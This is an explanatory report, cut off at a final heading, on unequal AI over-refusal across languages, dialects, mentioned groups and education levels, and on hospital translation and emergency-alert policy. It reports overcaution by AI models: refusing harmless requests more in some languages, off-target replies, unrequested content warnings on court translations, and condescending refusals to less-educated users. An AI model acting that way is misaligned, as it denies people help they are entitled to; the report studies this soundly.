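Most tests of over-refusal use English prompts and report one average, so they cannot show whether a model refuses some people more than others. Refusals can depend on the user's language, how users write or describe themselves, and which group of people a request mentions. The last of these is easy to confuse with who is asking. For example, a model may refuse to give a Mexican woman a bread recipe because she asks in Spanish, or refuse an American's question in English about Mexican immigrants because it contains the word "Mexican".

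### Everyday requests in five Indian languages

The clearest sign of a language gap comes from *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four publicly downloadable models the same 200 harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal or an answer. The table shows the share of prompts that each model refused.

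| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 15.0% | 11.1% |
| Sarvam-M | 1.5% | 4.0% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |

The average refusal rate is 1.6% in English and 6.9% in the Indian languages. The researchers also ran each prompt four more times, each with a different note in front of it. Across all five versions combined, every model refused significantly more often in every Indian language than in English, a total of 20 comparisons. Even Sarvam-M, a model tuned for Indian languages, refused more than three times as often in them as in English.

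The extra refusals did not make the models safer. On a separate set of harmful prompts, the models refused an average of 78% in English and 75% in the Indian languages. In Kannada, Qwen3-32B refused more of the harmless prompts than in English and fewer of the harmful ones (64% against 81%). Gemma was stricter overall in Kannada, where it refused 93% of the harmful prompts, compared with 72% in English.

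The notes widened the gap. When a note told the models that they were in a formal safety test, refusals of harmless prompts rose to 11.3% in the Indian languages and 2.8% in English. These rises are noisy, and only three of the 24 combinations of model and language showed a statistically significant increase. With a milder note, saying only that a safety team would log and review the replies, the rates were 8.9% and 2.1%. An operator could easily put a sentence like that in a chatbot's standing instructions without suspecting that it might increase refusals more for Kannada speakers than for English speakers.

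Some of the gap is probably measurement error. Native speakers checked 320 labels in each Indian language, and the Telugu reviewer rejected 68. The reviewer judged all 68 responses to be answers, which the labelling model had marked as refusals, so the Telugu refusal figures are too high. But leaving out Telugu only lowers the average for the Indian languages to just over 6%.

Translation is a bigger worry, because a program translated the harmless prompts and a garbled prompt is harder for a model to answer. The labelling model also counted any reply with no substantive help as a refusal, so some of the counted refusals may have been confused replies. The exact ratio between the languages is uncertain too, because Gemma's 1.0% in English amounts to two prompts. The four models are mid-sized and had reasoning switched off where it was available, so the results may not apply to the strongest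 chatbots.

### Prompts that models refuse more often in English

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for GPT-5.2. The researchers asked the model to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and in Swahili. It refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

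Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person" and 11.8% of those about an "Asian person". It did not refuse the same prompts in Swahili, which suggests that certain English words triggered the refusals.

It is less clear that the English speakers were worse off, because they sometimes got a refusal where Swahili speakers got a stereotype. Zhang and colleagues regard the prompts as neutral, but an opening such as "A Black person tends to..." invites a generalisation. The model used to judge GPT-5.2's completions on race and ethnicity classified 39% of those in English and 51% of those in Swahili as containing a stereotype.

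Poor translation may also partly explain the zero. The Swahili prompts came from Google Translate, and native speakers found errors throughout, including an invented word for "Sikh". A check that would have flagged a group's correct name might miss a mistranslated one.

Chinese had a similar effect in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026). The researchers asked models to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language, which a forum moderator might reasonably want. Refusals, including rewrites that came with a lecture, were most common for Spanish posts, at over 40% for Gemma 2 9B. They were rarest for Chinese posts, at 0.44% for GPT-4o mini, and most of the other languages had lower refusal rates than English. But the posts came from different collections in each language, and the Spanish ones may just have been harder to rewrite.

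A second experiment avoids that problem because it starts from the same English posts. GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite 11.8% of them. When the researchers translated the posts into Chinese, had the model rewrite them and translated the results back, refusals fell to 1.1%. The translation may have softened some insults. Im and colleagues also suspect that models overlook offensive content in Chinese, so the low rate may not reflect good judgment. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

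### Replies that miss the question

A model can also fail someone without refusing. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, tested models on 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a guide to getting an edge in online exams. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the prompts into African languages. The researchers then sorted the replies into answers, refusals and deflections, which here means off-target or incoherent replies. These are averages over the eight models with published results for harmless prompts:

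| Language | Answered | Refused | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.6% | 47.8% | 12.6% |
| Swahili | 37.6% | 44.6% | 17.8% |
| Amharic | 31.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Yoruba | 28.8% | 33.0% | 38.3% |
| Average of six African languages | 32.5% | 39.6% | 27.9% |

Akinode and colleagues found no clear gap in refusals between English and the African languages, although the average refusal rate was higher in English. English speakers also got more answers, because off-target replies were less than half as common in English. Counting only refusals would make the service look best for Yoruba speakers, who got the fewest answers.

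An answer to a different question can be worse for users than a refusal, because they have to notice the mismatch themselves. A trader who asks in Yoruba how to register a business, for example, might get a fluent paragraph about opening a bank account. Users of the Social Security bot had the same problem with its wrong stock answers.

The models failed in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41% of the prompts in English and about 24% in the African languages, but its off-target replies rose from 12% to 39%. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of the English prompts and 68% of the Swahili ones, so its zero refusals in the sentence-completion experiment do not mean it is generally lenient in Swahili.

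These refusal rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because the prompts were meant to look suspicious. The labels are also less reliable in some languages than in others. In a check of replies to other prompts from the same project, native speakers agreed with the labelling model 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic.

### Each model has its own worst language

Refusal rates also differ between languages with plenty of training data. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court works in German, French and Italian, and its staff use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal cases contain descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which can lead a model to refuse this routine work.

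*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals across languages using a test called TF-RefusalBench. The test contains 100 disturbing passages from public rulings, each produced in German, French, Italian and English. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of requests to translate a passage into French but only 1.9% of requests to translate one into German. GPT-OSS 20B refused most often when the output was Italian (9.0%) and least often when it was English (4.4%), while Qwen3 32B did not refuse any requests.

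Gemma 4 almost never refused either, but it added a content warning to 41% of its translations into English and 20% of those into Italian. A count of refusals would not include these warnings. The clerk gets a translation with a comment on the case that is not in the original, and Wuhrmann and colleagues point out that staff could take such comments as an attempt to influence their judgment.

The two models that refused often, Llama and GPT-OSS, were more likely to refuse when the instruction was in the language of the disturbing passage than when it was in the language of the output. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. The same request also sometimes succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. A clerk who gets a refusal could try again, or write the instruction in the output language.

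Smaller models had different weaknesses on similar texts. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) asked four such models to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, with and without stating the user's role.

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no role stated | 18.8% | 12.5% | 25.6% |
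| Llama 3.1 8B, user works for a supreme court | 69.0% | 23.4% | 28.5% |
| Apertus 8B, no role stated | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Apertus 8B, user works for a supreme court | 3.9% | 19.3% | 2.5% |

When users stated no role, Llama 3.1 refused requests in German more often than in any other language tested, whereas the larger Llama 3.3 refused least often when it had to write in German. The tasks differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show that it is risky to assume a related model will have the same language gap.

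Guides to using chatbots commonly advise people to explain who they are, but a lawyer who did so with Llama 3.1 in English would have lost most of her answers to refusals. The other two models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3 8B, refused at most 0.5% of the paragraphs in any language, with or without the role, so developers can evidently avoid the problem.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test, covers 24 models and eight languages. Its requests ask for help with gaining power, such as winning a promotion, or taking it from others. Most models refused much more often in some languages than in others. For each type of request, the odds ratio between a model's most and least refused languages was about 1.5 to 2 times what chance alone would produce. The most refused languages varied widely from model to model, so these differences largely cancelled out in the average.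 Averaged over the models, refusal rates in the eight languages stayed within five percentage points of each other for every type of request.

This average across 24 models is the best evidence against the idea that chatbots in general refuse speakers of one language more than another. But each user talks to a single model, which may still do so. An operator that wants to know how its chatbot treats Hindi speakers has to test it in Hindi, and again whenever the model changes.

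### Why the results point in different directions

English dominates the text that models learn from. Zhang and colleagues report that English makes up about 43% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages used in training, and Swahili about 0.01%. Developers also do most of their safety training in English. This imbalance could make models refuse harmless requests more often or less often in other languages than in English.

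The language of a request can affect refusals in two ways. First, a model trained to refuse requests containing certain English words may not refuse when their Swahili or Chinese equivalents appear, so harmless requests with alarming vocabulary are refused more often in English. Second, a model trained on few everyday requests in Kannada may be less able to tell what a new one is about or whether it is harmless. It may then refuse the request or misinterpret it and give an irrelevant answer.

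Most of the evidence fits this account. Requests with sensitive content, such as sentences about race, hateful posts and suspicious-looking questions about exams, mostly drew more refusals in English, while everyday requests drew more in the Indian languages. *PowerBench* includes both kinds of request. When users wanted to advance themselves without disadvantaging anyone else, the models refused most often in Swahili and nearly least often in English. On a comparison set of sensitive requests, such as dark fiction and one-sided arguments, they refused least often in Swahili, and English and Hindi tied for the most refusals.

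Still, this is a conjecture. Of those *PowerBench* results, only the higher refusal rate for Swahili in the self-advancement requests was statistically significant. The Swiss results don't fit it, because French and German are both well represented in training data. The researchers also couldn't examine GPT-5.2's internal workings to see why it refused.

Translation errors make it harder to compare languages, because they can remove a trigger word or turn a clear request into nonsense. But they cannot explain all of the difference, since off-target replies to prompts in African languages were more than twice as common as in English even after native speakers had corrected the prompts. A better test would have native speakers write the requests themselves, which would also capture the spelling, slang and mixing of languages of real users.

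### The group that a prompt mentions

Trigger words are often the names of groups. In the hate-speech experiment by Im and colleagues, models refused English posts in the nationality category 1.63 times as often as English posts overall. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political views, but 0.81 for gender and sex, meaning that models refused those posts less often than average.

The models had no information about who was asking, but their refusals may still have a disparate impact, because people often ask about their own group. A Jewish student who wants help replying to an abusive message about Jews is more likely to trigger a filter on the word "Jewish" than a classmate who never has to write such a reply.

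A gap in refusal rates means something different when the requests are harmful. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) put the names of 41 groups into 800 hostile requests, such as one for a blog post arguing that a nationality deserves no healthcare. Across three models from 2024, refusals were most common when the target was Mexicans, Jews, Muslims or transgender people, and among the least common when it was Americans, Canadians, the French or Taoists.

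A refusal is the right response to a harmful request about a group, so the groups with the fewest refusals have the least protection. Refusals of harmless requests disadvantage people who ask about the groups with the most refusals. A table of refusal rates by group is therefore hard to interpret unless it separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Dialect and education

A user's English dialect could also matter. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard American English version that expressed the same intent. The models scored the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and aggression, and generally gave the African American English versions worse ratings. The gap was larger when a model was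 given both versions together or when the prompt named the dialects.

This experiment did not measure refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about them. But a safeguard that classifies messages as hostile or not makes a similar judgment. If it wrongly rated a dialect as aggressive, it would block more harmless messages from people who use that dialect. Safeguards normally score one message at a time, so the smaller gap, found when tweets were rated separately, is the better guide. Training the models to give both versions the same score reduced that gap for some traits but not others.

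The most direct evidence on education is older. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short invented biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country.

| Model | Refused with no biography | Refused for a less educated, non-native speaker |
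|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (2024) | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Only Claude refused these users more often. It sometimes refused to answer questions that it answered correctly for other people, and one refusal described the question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". With less educated users from some countries, it avoided subjects such as anatomy and women's health, where a refusal could do harm. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones.

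All three models got more of the questions about misconceptions wrong when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Counting only refusals would have missed that GPT-4 gave some users worse answers.

Few people give a chatbot a paragraph about their background, and the biographies were close to caricature, which may have exaggerated the effect. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that chatbots with a memory store such details and use them later, so a model may have access to a user's background even if she doesn't mention it in that conversation. All three models are now obsolete, so their refusal rates are only of historical interest. The experiment would be cheap to repeat on a current model because it needs only 1,817 questions and a handful of biographies.

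### One threshold, unequal results

A system can produce gaps like these even when it applies the same rule to every message. Many systems answer only when the model's confidence is above a set threshold. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that this practice can widen the difference in accuracy between groups while average accuracy improves.

Suppose a benefits chatbot gets 1,000 questions in English and 1,000 in Kannada, and withholds any answer that falls below the confidence threshold. In English, its more confident answers are more likely to be right. In Kannada, it is less accurate and usually less confident, and its confident answers are no more likely to be right than its other answers.

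| | English | Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| Correct if it answered everything | 900 (90%) | 750 (75%) |
| Questions it answers with the threshold | 800 | 400 |
| Correct among those answers | 760 (95%) | 300 (75%) |
| Correct answers it withholds | 140 | 450 |

The threshold raises overall accuracy from 82.5% to 88.3%, so the operator concludes that it works, but only English speakers get more reliable answers. Their answers are now right 95% of the time. Kannada speakers get far fewer answers than before, and those they get are no more reliable. The accuracy gap between the two groups has grown from 15 percentage points to 20, and the gap in the share of people who receive a correct answer has grown from 15 points to 46 (76% of English speakers against 30% of Kannada speakers).

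The 2020 paper covered only the accuracy of the answers a system gives, and left unequal rates of withheld answers between groups to later research. It also found that a threshold can work well if the model is equally accurate for every group without it. Improving this chatbot's Kannada would therefore help more than adjusting the threshold.

Thresholds on harmfulness can have a similar effect. Suppose a safeguard gives every message a harm score, the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve, and the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless standard English messages exceed it. If harmless messages in another language or dialect score higher by *d* standard deviations, with the same spread, the share that the safeguard wrongly blocks is:

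1 − Φ(2.33 − *d*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A shift of half a standard deviation raises wrongful blocks from 1% to 3.4%, and a shift of one standard deviation raises them to 9.2%. The threshold is far out in the tail, so a modest difference in average scores can multiply the number of people who get the fixed response. On this model, a shift of about 0.65 standard deviations would raise the refusal rate from the 1.6% that Garg and colleagues found in English to the 6.9% they found in the Indian languages.

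An operator can correct for this by raising the threshold for Kannada until the safeguard blocks 1% of harmless Kannada messages too. If harmful Kannada messages also score higher by the same amount, the safeguard will still block at least as large a share of them as it does in English. If only harmless messages score higher, the new threshold will let more harmful ones through, and the operator will need a better classifier.

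Software can usually identify the language of a message, so it is practical for an operator to set a separate threshold for each language. Separate thresholds for dialect or education would require the operator to guess each user's background from their writing, which many people would find offensive. Training and testing the safeguard on harmless messages from the people it now blocks too often is a better remedy for those differences.

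## Hospital instructions for patients who do not read English

A safeguard that blocks unchecked translations can also leave people without help. Suppose a mother who reads only Vietnamese is taking her son home from a US hospital, and he has a feeding tube in his nose. His discharge instructions explain how to use the tube, which medicines he needs and which symptoms mean he should come back. Software could translate them in seconds, but the hospital doesn't let staff hand out unchecked machine translations, and no translator is free until Monday. She gets the instructions in English, perhaps with a general Vietnamese leaflet about feeding tubes.

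### How many patients get a sheet they can read

About 26 million people in the United States do not speak, read or understand English well (officially, they have "limited English proficiency"), according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

*Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 discharges from one New England hospital. All 100 patients who preferred English got instructions in English, but only 8 of the 100 who preferred another language got them in that language. The study sampled equal numbers from five language groups, so 8% is not the hospital's overall rate for patients who prefer another language. Spanish speakers got instructions in their language most often, in 4 of 20 cases, and the overall rate would be closer to 20% if most of the hospital's non-English patients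 preferred Spanish.

Emergency patients did better in *Unveiling the gaps*, where 55% of those who preferred a language other than English got instructions in it, compared with 99% of English speakers. Return precautions, the warnings about when to come back, were included in 61% of the instructions for patients who preferred another language, compared with 91% for English speakers. If the two gaps were independent, about a third of the patients who preferred another language (0.55 × 0.61) went home with return precautions in that language, compared with 90% of English speakers.

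The harm this does is harder to establish. Austad and colleagues cite research in which patients with limited English were more often confused about their instructions after going home and had higher readmission rates for conditions such as heart failure, which patients largely have to manage themselves. But these patients may also have less money, worse insurance or no regular doctor who speaks their language. Austad and colleagues did not follow patients after discharge, so their study can't show whether a readable sheet would have prevented a readmission or a missed appointment. A hospital with too few translators could find out by choosing at random which sheets to translate first and comparing patients' outcomes.

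### The federal rule on machine translation

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Its regulation, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), lets hospitals use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex or technical language. Discharge instructions will usually meet all three conditions.

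The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) based this on research about older tools. When it proposed the rule, it reported that every study it had reviewed found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings", according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*.

The regulation requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to give patients with limited English meaningful access to care, and to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, but an unreviewed machine translation of a medicine list is an obvious breach. I suspect cautious hospital lawyers therefore worry more about the AI translation than about an English sheet the patient can't read.

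According to *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, HHS expects a human to review machine translations of critical documents "as soon as practicable". That wording seems to allow a hospital to give the mother with the feeding tube the translation now and check it afterwards, though the hospital would want legal advice before relying on it.

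The regulation was still in the federal code in mid-July 2026. Later that year, KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) described a new HHS rule that ended the use of disparate impact under Title VI, the 1964 ban on racial and national-origin discrimination in federally funded programs. Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, so the change could weaken a complaint that English-only sheets burden some groups more than others, even if the duty to review machine translations remains.

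A July 2025 Justice Department memo told federal agencies to cut their "non-essential" multilingual services and use AI to translate more cheaply, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026).

### How often the translations are wrong

The best comparison of AI and human translators is *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), a study from Seattle Children's Hospital. It divided 34 real instruction sheets into 148 short sections, which professional translators and a Microsoft translation program each translated into four languages. Other translators then scored the translations without knowing which ones came from the program. The table shows how often they found an error that could delay or impair care, or harm the patient.

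| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sheets, AI | Whole sheets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Some of the translation errors were alarming. One told parents to check that the "test tube" was in the right place before each feeding, where the original meant a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach. Another left out the instruction to take rescue medicine. A third warned of "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation.

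The professionals made mistakes too, with at least one serious error in more than half of their Chinese sheets. In Spanish, the AI's error rate per section was no worse than theirs. The AI had serious errors in 8 of the 34 Spanish sheets and the professionals had them in 4. That difference could easily be chance, but 34 sheets are too few to rule out a real one. Comparisons between languages are less reliable because different people scored each language.

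The hospital had also considered a large language model, but it chose the older type of program after language staff preferred its output in a small trial and informatics leaders worried that a language model would invent things. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about the chatbots most people now use.

In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 discharge instructions into Spanish, and physicians and medical interpreters scored the results. The reviewers flagged one translation for its Spanish term for "concussion", then decided that the term was acceptable. Finding no unacceptable translations in 100 is a very good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the study had no human translations for comparison.

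The evidence for other languages is much more limited. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested three public tools from September 2024 on four short instruction sheets.

| Tool | Albanian sheets with potentially harmful errors | Portuguese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
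| Microsoft Copilot | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Google Translate | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Some of the problems came from abbreviations, which the tools mistranslated or left unexplained. None of ChatGPT-4's translations was judged harmful, but there were only 12, so its true rate of harmful sheets could have been as high as 22%. The Vietnamese result looks far better than Seattle's, but these sheets had only 65 to 109 words, compared with a median of 243 in Seattle, and longer sheets have more opportunities for error. Only one translator scored each language, and the two studies defined harm differently.

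Older studies found a similar gap between languages. In one cited by Wu and colleagues, Google Translate got 94% of common emergency department phrases right in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian. Developers have since replaced the language models used in both 2026 studies. Current models are probably better, but a hospital would still have to test them in each language.

### Where withholding makes sense

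There is a strong case for withholding the Somali translations in Seattle. Serious errors appeared in 92% of sections, so a parent following the sheet would almost certainly encounter one. A parent who can't read English at least knows she needs help when she is given an English sheet, but she may not realize that a fluent translation is wrong.

The case for giving Spanish-speaking patients an English sheet instead of an AI translation is weak. AI translations into Spanish had about the same error rate as professional ones, and a patient who cannot read English gets no information from an English sheet. A single hospital policy for every language would therefore be too strict for Spanish or too lax for Somali.

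Withholding machine translations also protects patients less than it seems to, because they can get their own. The Vietnamese mother can photograph the English sheet and translate it with a free app in the parking lot. The hospital didn't choose that app, and nobody there will review the translation or see its mistakes. Carreras Tartak and colleagues point out that clinical staff who want to translate a sheet often turn informally to tools such as Google Translate, which hospitals generally haven't approved and can't audit.

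A hospital that is allowed to use AI translations might treat them as an excuse to stop paying translators. This seems a real risk when the hospital is short of money, and it is a reason to keep requiring human review, regardless of when the review happens.

### Three policies for one sheet

Suppose 100 families who read Vietnamese and another 100 who read Spanish take home sheets like those in Seattle. The hospital could give them English only, an unchecked AI translation, or an AI translation that a translator checks the next day. The last row assumes that a checked translation is about as good as a professional one.

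| Policy | Sheets the family can read tonight | Vietnamese sheets with a serious error | Spanish sheets with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | None, without help | 0 | 0 |
| Unreviewed AI translation | All | 82 | 24 |
| AI translation, reviewed next day | All | 82 tonight, about 38 after review | 24 tonight, about 12 after review |

The zeros in the first row are misleading because they count only translation errors, not the mistakes people make when they can't read the English sheet. A mother who can't read it has to remember what the nurse said, ask a relative who may not know the medical words, or phone the hospital and hope that someone speaks Vietnamese. She may still miss a warning sign or feed her son through a tube that has moved.

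With the unreviewed translation, she can read nearly everything right away, including the clinic's phone number and the date of the next appointment, but she may act on a mistranslated line. Not every error classed as serious leads to harm. Some would only delay care, and she might realise that "test tube" makes no sense. She would be much less likely to notice that a sentence about medicine was missing.

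Delayed review gives her the same sheet tonight and a corrected one tomorrow. This works well for an instruction about removing stitches in ten days but not for one about tonight's feeding, because the correction may arrive after the harm. She may also never see a correction posted to an English-language patient portal, so someone who speaks Vietnamese should phone her about any change that affects her son's care. This policy costs the hospital more than the other two, but probably less than translating every sheet from scratch. Martos and colleagues report that professional translations can arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more often take several days.

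I would choose delayed review for Vietnamese, but before the family leaves, an interpreter, by phone if necessary, should go through the instructions on medicines, that night's care and when to come back. Hospitals already have to offer interpreters to patients who need them, and a few minutes would be enough to catch the test tube error. For Somali, with a tool as poor as the one in Seattle, I would withhold the translation and have the interpreter spend longer with the family. For Spanish, the interpreter could concentrate on doses, and reviewers would rarely find much to correct later.

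Hospitals could also avoid much of this work by translating standard paragraphs before anyone needs them. Then only the doctor's own additions would need translating on the day. In Seattle, 27 of the 34 sheets consisted entirely of template text. The sheets were chosen for variety, so the share in everyday use may differ, but it is probably large.

### Emergency alerts translated in advance

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, has taken this approach to emergency alerts on mobile phones. The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2025) sets out templates for 18 kinds of alert, including tornadoes, flash floods, tsunamis, fires and unsafe drinking water. The templates are available in English and the 13 next most common languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Haitian Creole, Hindi, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian,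 Spanish, Tagalog and Vietnamese. They also include videos in American Sign Language. When officials send an alert, the phone will show it in the owner's chosen language, followed by the English version.

Fixed text suits emergency alerts because there are only a few kinds of emergency, and everyone in the path of a tornado needs much the same advice. The recipient may have only minutes to act, which leaves no time for a translator. The FCC had professionals translate the templates and asked native speakers for comments, and it refused to use machine translation.

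The English templates were also drafted with unusual care. In the tornado templates, "substantial shelter" became "sturdy shelter". A warning not to go out into "the calm of the hurricane eye" became "Do NOT go outside if the wind calms!" Research suggests that people are less likely to act on a warning that doesn't describe the threat, so the FCC also dropped two general templates that told people to evacuate or take shelter without saying why. A chatbot's refusal has a similar fault when it gives no reason.

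Officials can add their agency's name, the place, the time the danger should end and a web link to a warning. Nobody translates these additions, so an Arabic reader will see an Arabic warning with an English place name. The FCC judged that translating them automatically was not yet technically feasible and could cause confusion. The sign language videos can't include them.

Officials also don't have to use the templates. GAO found that state and local authorities sent most of their phone alerts only in English from December 2019 to December 2024. A phone set to a language without a template will show the alert in English, according to an earlier FCC notice. Somali is one of those languages, so a Somali-speaking family could get both hospital instructions and phone alerts in English.

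Phone companies do not have to support the templates yet. The FCC adopted them in January 2025 but did not publish them in the official register until that December, and the companies' 30 months to comply began at publication. The deadline is 12 June 2028, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Sets Compliance Deadline* (2026). Prompt publication would have brought the templates to phones nearly a year sooner.

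One anecdote suggests that translated alerts can save lives. Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, who studies translated weather warnings, interviewed a Spanish-speaking family that survived a tornado in Kentucky in 2021. *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages* (Kemp, 2025) reports that the family misunderstood the English alert and thought they should shelter on a higher floor. A Spanish alert then sent them downstairs just before the storm destroyed the upper floor. *National Weather Service no longer translating products, putting non-English speakers at risk* (O'Malley, 2025) reports instead that they ignored the English alert because they didn't understand it. In both accounts, the family took shelter only after the Spanish alert.

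### Three weeks without translated forecasts

The National Weather Service, the US forecasting agency, relies on AI to translate longer and more varied texts. By 2025, a system from the company Lilt was translating forecasts, watches and warnings into Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. Templates could not replace it, because forecasts are different every day. According to the University of Illinois, bilingual forecasters used to spend up to an hour translating one text, and the AI translates some texts in five to seven minutes.

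The agency's contract with Lilt lapsed at the start of April 2025, during the spring storm season, and the translations stopped. Readers had only the English version unless somebody local translated it. Sheri Badger, an emergency manager in King County, Washington, told PBS that her group had relied on the agency's translations and would now have to start working on its own. About three weeks later, the agency signed a new contract and the service resumed.

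The AI translations stopped because the agency let the contract run out, not because it considered them unsafe, and people who needed a translation got English. The agency's Spanish phone alerts use stored templates rather than AI, so the lapse should not have affected them. Stored translations don't depend on a supplier's contract, which is a good reason to use them for the most urgent messages and AI for the rest.

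The new contract is worth $600,000 a year, down from about $1 million, and leaves the agency with limited ability to improve its translation models, according to Nextgov. It also ruled out starting work on AI models for more languages before April 2026. Somali was one of ten languages the agency had told the FCC it was working to support.

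## When the fixed response costs more than the answer it replaces

The eight cases differ in why people get a fixed response and in what they can do next.

| Case | What triggers the default | What the person gets | Best-supported harm | Real outcomes measured? | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan notices | A lender must disclose terms or explain a rejection | A model form or a ticked reason | Misunderstanding | Mostly comprehension; one payday-loan trial counted later loans | Other lenders; asking for the reasons |
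| Social Security phone bot | A caller asks the bot a question | One of 74 stock answers | Giving up, though the bot's share is unknown | Only for callers who reached an employee | An employee after a wait; a local office |
| GOV.UK Chat | A filter fires, a draft breaks a rule, or the guidance has a gap | A message declining the question | Unanswered questions | No | Guidance pages; helplines; other chatbots |
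| Crisis-line messages | A user mentions suicide | A crisis number | Few people call | Calls after a search advertisement, but not later safety | Friends; clinicians |
| Frontier models | A classifier flags a topic | A refusal or a weaker model's answer | Blocked harmless work | No | Another model; colleagues; verified access |
| Five ways of declining | The researchers assigned it | A refusal, a redirection or a vague answer | Frustration | No, only ratings | None needed, since the task was imaginary |
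| Language, dialect and education | A model misjudges a harmless request | A refusal or an off-target reply | Unequal refusal rates | No, only test prompts | Trying again in English; another model |
| Hospital instructions | No approved translation exists | An English sheet | Instructions the patient can't read | Not in the translation studies | An interpreter; a relative; a free app |

### Patterns and exceptions

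Hardly anyone has tracked whether people who received a default response went on to solve their problem. The closest evidence comes from the payday-loan trial and the search advertisement, where researchers counted what people did next. The case against many defaults is therefore largely inferred from what people read, rated or failed to get, and the true losses could be smaller or larger than critics assume.

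Whether a user gets a fixed response often depends more on the company than on the request. On protein-design prompts, Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high from Anthropic's service as from the others, with a plausible range of about 6 to 78 times after allowing for the small number of models. The operator's instructions in the system prompt can also matter. When the team tried four other system prompts on a subset of the questions, refusal rates moved by at most 7 percentage points for the Anthropic models but by 27 to 87 points for the three others. First replies to people who mention suicide are an exception, since all 17 chatbots in the crisis-line audit made a referral almost every time.

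Most of the fixed texts are easy to read, but they either don't fit the question or leave out what to do next. The old mortgage forms and the English hospital sheets are exceptions, and redesigning the forms or translating the sheets directly addresses the problem.

### Chow's rule

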